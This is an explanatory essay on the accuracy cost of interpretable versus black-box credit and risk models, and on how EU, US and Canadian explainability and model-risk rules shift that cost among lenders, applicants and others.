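# Who bears the cost when regulation favors interpretable AI models

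## What is an interpretable model, and what could it cost to require one?

Lenders, hospitals, insurers and courts use statistical models to predict things such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will get worse, or a defendant will be arrested again. Some of these models are simple enough for a person to read from start to finish. Others combine thousands of small calculations, and not even the engineers who built them can follow how a particular prediction came about. Various laws and supervisory rules, called explainability mandates here, require firms to explain automated decisions or the models behind them. These mandates can push firms toward simpler models. If a simpler model predicts less well, someone ends up worse off, and that may not be the firm the mandate applies to.

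### One applicant, two models

Take an invented loan applicant who missed a card payment four months ago, owes 80 percent of the limit on her cards and opened her oldest account nine years ago. One lender uses a scorecard with three lines:

| Question | Points if yes | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months? | +2 | +2 |
| Card balances above half the limit? | +1 | +1 |
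| Oldest account more than five years old? | −1 | −1 |

Her total is 2, and this lender refuses anyone with 2 or more points. She can check the sum by hand. She can also see that paying her cards down below half the limit would bring her to 1 point and get her the loan. A model is interpretable by design when a person can directly follow every step from the inputs to the decision, as she can here. Short decision trees are also interpretable by design.

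Real scorecards can be nearly as short. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) reproduces a five-line scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. An algorithm chose the lines and the points. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

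A second lender scores the same applicant with gradient boosting, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The first tree sorts past borrowers by a few yes-or-no questions and gives each group a number, which is often a poor guess. Each later tree fits the errors left by the trees before it. With 500 trees and three questions on each path, the applicant's score is a sum of 500 numbers that depends on 1,500 answers. Suppose it comes to a 9 percent chance of default, and the lender approves her. Inspecting the arithmetic does little to explain the score, because her card balance appears in hundreds of trees and its effect in each depends on everything else about her. This is a black-box model, one too complex for a person to follow. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common software versions of boosting. Large neural networks are also black boxes.

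A generalized additive model keeps a scorecard's readable form but is more flexible. It replaces the points with curves, one per input, and adds them up. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write it as F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where the algorithm learns each curve f from data. A lender can plot the curve for income and see how predicted risk changes with income. Newer versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. One of these, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), fits its curves by boosting.

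Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps from methods such as EBM are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. The number of plots also makes such models hard to read in practice, since a model with 20 inputs and a term for every pair has 20 curves and 190 heat maps.

A monotonicity constraint lets an increase in an input move a model's prediction in only one direction. A lender can use one to ensure that more debt relative to income never lowers anyone's estimated risk. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev 2025) describes how XGBoost and LightGBM enforce the constraint during training, by restricting the splits a tree may use and limiting the numbers at the ends of its branches. On credit data, this reduced AUC by between zero and about 2.9 percent. The constrained model still has the 1,500 answers, so it remains a black box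 even though it follows the constraint.

AUC is the usual measure of model performance in this field. It is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter (or sick patient) as riskier than a random non-defaulter (or healthy one), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two defaulters and three people who repaid make six pairs, and a model that ranks the defaulter as riskier in five of them has an AUC of about 0.83. AUC measures only ranking, so a model can score well and still overstate everyone's risk. It also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

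The second lender could also use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for a black-box model's output. SHAP, for example, assigns each input a share of the prediction. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and the lender wouldn't need the original. An explanation that matches the model for nine in ten applicants is wrong for the tenth, who can't tell that theirs is wrong.

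### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

In the older view, accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other. DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart of this trade-off in a 2016 call for proposals. Mumuni and Mumuni drew a similar one in 2025, though they added that simple models compete on simpler problems. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth and points out that DARPA's chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

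Rudin claims only that accuracy and interpretability don't *necessarily* trade off, and the claim is strongest for structured data (tables whose columns, such as income or number of missed payments, already mean something to a person). For images, Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains, and argues that engineers can build some interpretability into them.

The evidence in the paper comes partly from Rudin's own projects. In one, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models, correcting the data and refitting brought much larger improvements. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offenses had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.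 Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest in which interpretable models matched the black boxes. These cases show that interpretable models are not always less accurate, but three cases are too few to show that they rarely are.

Rudin gives a theoretical argument for the general claim. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best model's. A finite dataset is not enough to identify one best model, so the set is often large. Quite different algorithms tend to score about the same, which suggests that this happens in practice. A large and varied set probably contains some models that simpler functions can approximate well, so it probably also contains a simple model that is both interpretable and accurate.

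Rudin offers this as a conjecture ("I suspect this happens often in practice"). A model belongs to the set if it falls within the margin, so even if the conjecture is right, an interpretable model may be slightly less accurate. A hospital that scores a few hundred patients may never notice a loss of half a percentage point, but a bank with millions of loans might.

Larger comparisons have since put the claim to the test. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found "no strict trade-off". TabArena is a bigger and tougher test. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, picked 51 datasets by hand out of 1,053 and rated methods by Elo, the chess system, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected 91 percent of wins. Cheng, Gao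 and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the leaderboard as it stood in late October 2026:

| Method | Elo | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% |

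Elo reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much. A well-tuned LightGBM should beat a well-tuned EBM on about 71 percent of datasets, but their results in the last column are fairly close. The EBM slightly outperforms XGBoost at its default settings, so using a black-box model without tuning it can sacrifice as much performance as switching to an interpretable one. Plain linear models, which many people picture when they hear "interpretable", fall further behind.

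The top row has changed most since Rudin wrote. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic, that then predicts on a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reported a typical accuracy gain of 2 to 4 percentage points over boosted trees, and the models have improved since. The performance penalty for using an interpretable model has grown because the best available models have improved.

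Two further results complicate the ranking. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several inputs acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, because a sum of separate curves cannot represent such interactions. But simple structure may help when conditions change. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed a whole region of cases from the training data and then tested on that region. Their additive model with pairwise terms lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. Two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, and the removals were artificial, so the result is only a promising sign for lenders facing a recession.

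Current evidence suggests that a good modern interpretable model is slightly less accurate than boosted trees on an average tabular dataset, and further behind foundation models. On some datasets, it loses no accuracy.

### Four kinds of cost

The performance penalty, in the strict sense, is lost accuracy. Lenders make loans to people who default or refuse people who would have repaid, and doctors miss illnesses that a better model would have caught.

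Requiring interpretable models also adds engineering and compliance work. Finding the best short model is a harder computational problem than fitting a large one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and described an "interpretability tax": an algorithm that searches for optimal small trees took roughly 100 times as long to train as an ordinary decision tree. The absolute difference was small, however, because the study capped every method at 300 seconds. Staff are the larger expense. Rudin mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, and says that many organizations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. Firms must also document and validate interpretable models, as they must with black boxes.

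The loss of secrecy matters most to companies that sell predictions. The vendor of COMPAS earns license fees, but Rudin sees no clear way to make money from three rules that fit on an index card. The lost fees are a transfer and not a loss to society, because the court or hospital that would have paid them keeps the money. Firms also worry that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that if paying down debt improves a credit score, it should also improve creditworthiness, and that a model that is easy to trick was badly designed. This argument is persuasive for debt but less so for anything an applicant can change only on paper.

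A firm that cannot meet a rule cheaply may delay a useful model or never build it. This harm is the hardest to see because the people the model would have helped do not know what they missed. Rudin concedes that a mandate that is too broad "could reduce industrial participation" where machine learning would do some good.

The wording of the rule determines which of these costs arise. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes banning black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Under that rule, the accuracy loss is zero by definition, but the other three costs remain. A milder version would let firms keep the black box but require them to publish the interpretable alternative's accuracy.

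### Legal obligation and economic incidence

Suppose a city requires cafés to pay a tax of $1 on each cup of coffee they sell. If a café then raises its price by 70 cents, its customers bear 70 cents of the tax and the café bears 30, which may come out of the owner's profit or, later, the staff's wages. Economic incidence is this final division of the burden, as opposed to the legal duty to pay. The share that reaches customers through prices, here 70 percent, is the pass-through. It depends on how readily buyers and sellers cut back when the price changes, and hardly at all on who has the legal duty. If the city taxed coffee drinkers instead, cafés would have to lower their prices, and each side would bear about the same share as before.

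An explainability mandate works the same way in this respect. The legal duty falls on the lender or the hospital, or on the company that supplies the model. The cost can land on any of these:

- shareholders, through lower profits
- customers, through higher interest rates, premiums or fees
- rejected applicants who would have repaid but whom the cruder model ranks as too risky
- patients, through a missed or late diagnosis
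- insurers, which pay for treatment that a better prediction would have avoided
- taxpayers, who fund public hospitals and may have to rescue failing banks
- regulators, who need staff to check the models

Lost accuracy differs from a tax in two ways. First, the city can spend the dollar it collects, but nobody can use a prediction that was never made. Second, lost accuracy benefits some people. If the cruder model confuses safe and risky borrowers, some risky borrowers get cheaper loans at the expense of safe ones. The average borrower's loss can therefore be small even when the shift from one borrower to another is large.

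Interpretable models also have benefits. People find errors in models they can read. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin says a post-hoc explanation would also have exposed that mistake, so finding such errors doesn't always require an interpretable model. Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If staff get each entry on a 130-entry form wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one mistake.

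People can also contest decisions they understand. Rudin gives the example of a lender whose rules include refusing anyone with both a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only that rule, and can answer that the delinquency is somebody else's. If a risk score left out the seriousness of the current charge, as COMPAS does, a judge who could read how the score was calculated would see the omission at once and could allow for it.

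An interpretability requirement should be judged by its net cost, which is the four costs minus the value of finding errors and correcting decisions. Firms are poorly placed to judge this because much of the benefit goes to other people. Rudin observes that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. Such a vendor would resist an interpretable model even if society as a whole would gain from it.

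## Do credit and AI laws require interpretable models, or only explanations?

Nearly all credit and AI laws require only explanations. None of the main credit, data-protection and AI rules in the EU, the US and Canada requires a lender to use a scorecard or forbids gradient boosting. Most entitle a refused applicant to reasons, which a lender can try to produce from any kind of model. The pressure toward simpler models comes mostly from bank supervisors, who want more evidence when a model is harder to follow. That pressure eased in the US in April 2026.

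The rules fall into three kinds, and each creates a different cost. A ban on opaque models forces every firm whose best model is a black box to use one that performs worse. A duty to provide explanations lets the firm choose its model, but the firm must pay to produce the explanations. An approval burden also lets the firm choose, but makes it slower or more expensive to get a black box approved by the firm's own reviewers and its supervisor. A firm will accept that burden if the better model earns more than the extra work costs.

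| Rule | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Explanation, for the lender's staff | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation, for the applicant | Disputable |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation | In force |
| EU rules on banks' internal risk models | Approval burden | In force |
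| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Explanation | In force |
| US guidance on model risk | Approval burden, non-binding | Rewritten in April 2026 |
| Colorado's AI law | Disclosure and correction of data | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Approval burden | Starts May 1, 2027 |

No rule in the table bans opaque models. The closest thing to a ban is an airline security ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), in which the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted a directive that has police screen passenger records against set criteria. The court held that police may not use machine learning that changes those criteria, or their weights, without human review. It added that when an opaque system flags a passenger, it may be impossible to find out why, which would make the match hard to challenge. The ruling does not bind lenders, because it rests on that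 directive's requirement that the criteria be fixed in advance.

### What the AI Act asks of credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly by its use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and setting their credit scores. Fraud detection is exempt. The credit entry covers only natural persons, so a bank could face high-risk duties for its mortgage model but not for the model it uses on large companies.

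Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must make it "sufficiently transparent" for the company that uses it (the deployer) to interpret the output and use it properly. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. The provider must also write instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, how to interpret its results. The lender's staff must be able to make sense of a score, but nobody has to be able to follow the arithmetic behind it.

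Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interpret it correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A three-line scorecard can be read without such tools, so the drafters evidently expected some high-risk systems to be black boxes with explanation software attached. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", so a provider that gave up a lot of accuracy to make its model readable could struggle to comply.

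Article 86 lets an applicant who is seriously affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation concerns the decision, not how the model works. For example, a lender might write that its system estimated a 14 percent risk of default, that its limit is 10 percent, that high card balances were the main cause, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

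All these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27 and moved the date for credit assessment and other Annex III uses to December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its standards on how providers can comply. Until then, nobody can be sure how much transparency is "sufficient" for a boosted-tree credit model, and a strict standard could still make Article 13 stricter in practice than its text.

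Some duties did start on time. National authorities received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Banks must also tell customers when they are dealing directly with an AI system, as PYMNTS reported in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026). That rule applies to chatbots and synthetic voices, but it does not entitle anyone to the reasons for a refusal.

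It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. A bank could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The bank's argument seems stronger, since a right limited to high-risk systems can hardly apply before the definition of those systems does, but a court could disagree.

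The Act does favor one kind of simple model through its definition of AI. The definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so none of these duties apply to a scorecard whose points a credit manager chose by hand. They may apply if an algorithm fitted the points to data. European Commission guidelines from 2025 place some uses of logistic regression, the standard method for fitting scorecards, outside the definition, but how far that exemption reaches is debatable. It does not extend to explainable boosting machines. They learn from data as XGBoost does, and the Act treats the two alike even though a person can read an explainable boosting machine and cannot read an XGBoost model.

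### Data protection law and the two credit rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already gives Europeans a right to an explanation when a computer refuses them credit. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about what that phrase required and of whom, but two Court of Justice rulings have since resolved much of the disagreement.

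The first case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after it received her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one because it did not have the model.

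The ruling puts the legal duty on the company that can explain the score, though SCHUFA can recover the expense through the fees it charges lenders. The court did not define "draws strongly", so lenders can argue that a score was only one of several considerations.

The second case concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the customer after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked for the logic behind the check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

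A black-box lender can produce that kind of answer. Suppose the lender with the 500-tree model had refused the applicant. It could change her card balances in the model's input from 80 percent of the limit to 45, leave everything else alone, run the model again and tell her whether she would have passed. This takes a fraction of a second, and nobody needs to understand the trees. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy. Rerunning the real model satisfies them, but a simplified summary that misdescribes the model in her case might not. A lender with a short scorecard has less to worry about, because its explanation and its model can be the same thing.

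The court also limited how much secrecy firms must give up. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A bureau can therefore keep its formula from competitors, but it can no longer refuse to explain a score merely by calling the formula secret.

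A newer EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, avoids much of the dispute over whether a decision was "solely" automated because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Its national rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a human to review it. For consumer loans, the directive now does much of what Article 86 was meant to do, so the postponement of the AI Act hurt European borrowers less than the dates suggest.

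### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to give reasons when they take "adverse action", such as refusing an application. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant. The reasons must be specific, so a lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

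The official commentary to Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so lenders usually send a short list, known as reason codes. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a main factor because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against them, the notice must state "age of automobile". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. An American can therefore learn that their card balances were a problem but not how far to reduce them, which is the sort of information the European court had in mind.

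Under the commentary, a lender may pick the reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed. Suppose safer applicants get more points, and those who narrowly pass average 40 points for card balances and 30 for payment history. A refused applicant who scored 15 and 25 fell short by 25 points on card balances and 5 on payment history, so the lender lists card balances first.

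An additive score has one part per factor, so a lender can see how much each factor contributed. With a boosted model, the lender must first split the score among the inputs, using a post-hoc method such as SHAP. Regulation B permits this because it prescribes no single method. Compliance is simplest with additive models, whose form the drafters knew, but lenders may use other models if they can identify the true reasons for their decisions.

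In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees Regulation B, considered what happens when a lender cannot explain a credit decision. As Chase summarized it in *CFPB*, the duty to explain still applies to lenders that do not fully understand their own models. The circular therefore concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, which turned the duty to explain into a conditional ban. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy a lender must be able to check.

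A second circular, issued in 2023, told lenders not to tick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason was something else. For example, "purchasing history" might be too vague if an algorithm cut someone's credit because of where they shopped. Lee (2025) cited the circular's requirement for "specific and accurate reasons" in testimony to a House hearing.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income borrowers, reports that the bureau withdrew 67 documents together, generally because its policy is now to avoid issuing guidance. In its notice, the bureau did not dispute any of the documents' conclusions.

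The Act and Regulation B still bind lenders, and applicants can still sue. A judge could reach the circulars' conclusion from the regulation alone, which already requires lenders to give the principal reasons truthfully. Lenders have lost a clear statement of how the federal bureau would treat an unexplainable model. Enforcement is now less likely, which lowers the expected cost of using a black box without changing the legal requirements.

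### Rules about the data

Two recent American developments concern a model's inputs more than how the model works. PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) that the Federal Reserve warned in November about rent and employment records. Lenders use these records to assess people with little credit history, but the records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to consider, such as race. An applicant's rights also depend on how the lender got the record. If a consumer report contributed to a credit denial, the lender must name the company that supplied the report.

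Switching to an interpretable model would not remove this problem. A three-line scorecard with a line for rental history could discriminate as badly as a model with 500 trees, though an outsider would spot that line sooner. The warning is also not a Federal Reserve policy against complex models. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that the Fed's top regulator, Michelle Bowman, wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technology.

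Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it and then amended it. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that a bank must disclose that it uses AI in decisions that affect customers. The bank must also show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the law to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company can decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

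A requirement to disclose "all the data" behind a refusal applies equally to a boosted model and a scorecard if each has 20 inputs, but the burden grows with the number of inputs. A lender that uses 2,000 variables must be ready to show 2,000 values to each person it refuses and to handle the disputes that follow. Lenders that want to avoid this will use fewer variables, and may lose some accuracy. Applicants also benefit, because someone whose file contains another person's missed payment can use this right even without understanding how the model works.

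### Where supervisors make complexity expensive

Bank supervision is the one area where the rules favor simpler models, and in the EU this preference is strongest for the models that set a bank's capital. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is its owners' money, so that it can absorb losses. Large banks may calculate the required amount with their own risk models, but they need the supervisor's permission to use those models and to make material changes to them.

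The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. It expects such models to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, had given similar advice in 2023. A bank that wants to replace logistic regression with gradient boosting must therefore show that the gain in performance justifies the added complexity, or keep the simpler model.

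This rule is the closest of those covered here to Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well. It is milder in that a black box with a clear advantage can pass, but stricter in that a small advantage may not be enough. A bank with millions of loans might profit from an improvement that its supervisor considers too small to justify the complexity.

This affects ordinary borrowers because EU law requires the ratings a bank uses to calculate its capital requirements to also play an essential role in its credit approvals. A bank can't keep an interpretable model for the supervisor and base its lending on an unrelated one. It can use additional models, including black boxes, but it has to keep them consistent with the ratings or justify the differences.

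From 2011, American banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7, which told them to document their models, have independent experts challenge them and compare predictions with outcomes. It never required interpretable models. Still, a reviewer can check a scorecard's logic line by line, whereas a large ensemble needs more tests and specialist staff. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) notes that a move to machine learning can require new approaches to governance, compliance and validation, but can also mean fewer mistaken refusals and fewer loans to people who can't repay.

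On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe.

Under the new guidance, a more complex model still carries more inherent risk and should be tested more rigorously. But the guidance also gives banks more ways to validate black-box models. Reviewers traditionally judge whether a model is conceptually sound by examining the theory behind its construction, which is hard to do for a boosted model made of 500 algorithm-grown trees. The guidance accepts that for some models "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank can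 therefore validate a boosted model partly with post-hoc tools, without replacing it with one that people can read.

The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, much as the AI Act does, so a hand-written checklist needs no model review. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. Alongside the guidance, its *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would ask for public input on banks' use of AI.

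In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, but according to a footnote, it applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Conventional credit models remain under the April guidance. The OCC suggests that banks classify a use by what could go wrong and how much the system can do unsupervised, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. An interpretable model with a lot of power can therefore still rank as high-risk.

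Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh under the OCC's framework, along with others such as reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks is too weak. The group objects that the guidance ignores the risk of AI turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

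Regulation B already guarantees much of the first demand, at least on paper. The audits would add more, because an applicant who receives four reasons cannot check whether they are the true ones. Better Markets is also right that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate kind of risk. Examiners should not treat it as one, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept, yet Morrison Foerster's summary lists such a limit as an option for boards. Even as a critic, Better Markets is asking for better explanations and stronger checks, and none of its proposals, as reported, would ban black boxes.

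Canada is moving toward more supervision. Guideline E-23, from the federal financial supervisor, takes effect for banks and insurers on May 1, 2027. It expressly covers AI and machine learning, and requires closer review of riskier models, with complexity as one element of the risk. Like its American counterpart, it allows black-box models but requires more work from institutions that use them.

### What examiners accept in practice

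Banks' model teams must satisfy examiners as well as the written guidance, and there are signs that American banks treated the old guidance as more demanding than its wording. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers relied heavily on it. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model annually, which suggests that some had thought it did. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labeled guidance.

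Such habits can favor interpretable models even when no document does. A bank that isn't sure what an examiner will accept has a reason to submit the kind of model that examiners have approved for decades, such as a scorecard. It may predict a little less well, but the bank knows roughly how long the review will take. Online lenders without a bank charter face less of this pressure. They owe applicants the same reasons under Regulation B, but no federal bank examiner reviews their models unless they lend through a partner bank.

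It is too early to tell whether the April guidance has changed this. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor expects the new text to shape what examiners look for even though it isn't binding, and the American Banker piece predicts that examiners will keep asking questions. Both are forecasts by people who follow the industry, and better evidence is hard to get because American bank examinations are confidential. Outsiders can't count the black-box credit models that examiners have discouraged, or those that a bank's own compliance staff rejected before an examiner saw them.

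## How much performance do interpretable credit models lose?

On public credit data, a lender that replaces boosted trees with a well-built additive model loses little or no performance. Going back to plain logistic regression often lowers AUC by 0.03 to 0.06, and a checklist that turns every input into a yes or a no can do much worse. A person can read all three models, so the performance lost to interpretability depends on which model the lender adopts and which it gives up.

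### Fixing the direction of an input

The mildest restriction keeps the black box and only fixes the direction in which some inputs can move the prediction. Koklev measured the effect of these monotonicity constraints on accuracy by fitting every boosted model twice, with and without them. Both models in each pair used the same cases and inputs and were tuned over the same range of settings, so any difference in accuracy comes from the constraints. Five public datasets and three versions of boosting gave 15 comparisons. The table shows averages over the three versions.

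| Dataset | Cases | Inputs constrained | AUC lost | Brier score worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The percentages are relative, so the largest single loss, 2.9 percent with LightGBM on the Polish companies, would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87.

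The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. It matters to lenders that set interest rates by risk, because they need accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of borrowers. On the Polish data, the Brier score worsened by 13 percent while AUC fell by 2.4 percent, so a lender that checked only AUC would have missed most of the loss in performance.

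The amount of data matters because a constraint removes both false patterns and true ones. Suppose a model trains on 700 loans, and only 20 of those borrowers have four credit cards. One extra default among them raises the group's default rate by five percentage points, so an unconstrained model may assign high risk to a fourth card and low risk to a fifth. A constraint rules out that pattern, but it also rules out real patterns in which risk rises and then falls. With 829,000 training loans, as on Lending Club, chance patterns mostly average out. The unconstrained model then fits the right direction anyway, and adding the constraint changes very little.

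Dataset size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table, though. German Credit is the smallest dataset, yet its constraints barely reduced performance. With CatBoost, the constrained model even did slightly better, although 300 test loans are too few to rule out luck. Koklev suggests that the ratio of constraints to cases may matter instead, but the data don't support this either. The Polish set has 41 constraints for about 10,500 companies and German Credit has 4 for 1,000 loans, which is nearly the same ratio.

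A better clue comes from Koklev's test with the constraints deliberately reversed, so that a higher income, for example, had to raise the predicted risk. On Give Me Some Credit, this raised XGBoost's AUC loss from 0.2 percent to 21.2 percent, but on the Polish data the loss grew only 1.6-fold. If reversing the constraints does so little extra harm, many of those 41 financial ratios probably have no single right direction. A company can report a high return on assets, for instance, because it has sold nearly all its assets. The Polish loss therefore seems to come more from doubtful assumptions than from a small sample.

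A lender with a large portfolio loses almost no performance by imposing a few obvious constraints on its model, though the model remains a black box.

### Additive models

An additive model restricts the lender much more because every input must act through its own curve, but the measured losses are still small. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compared three models trained on loans that Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer platform, issued up to July 2015 and tested on later loans, up to December 2018. With all 87 inputs, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost 0.669 and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) 0.674.

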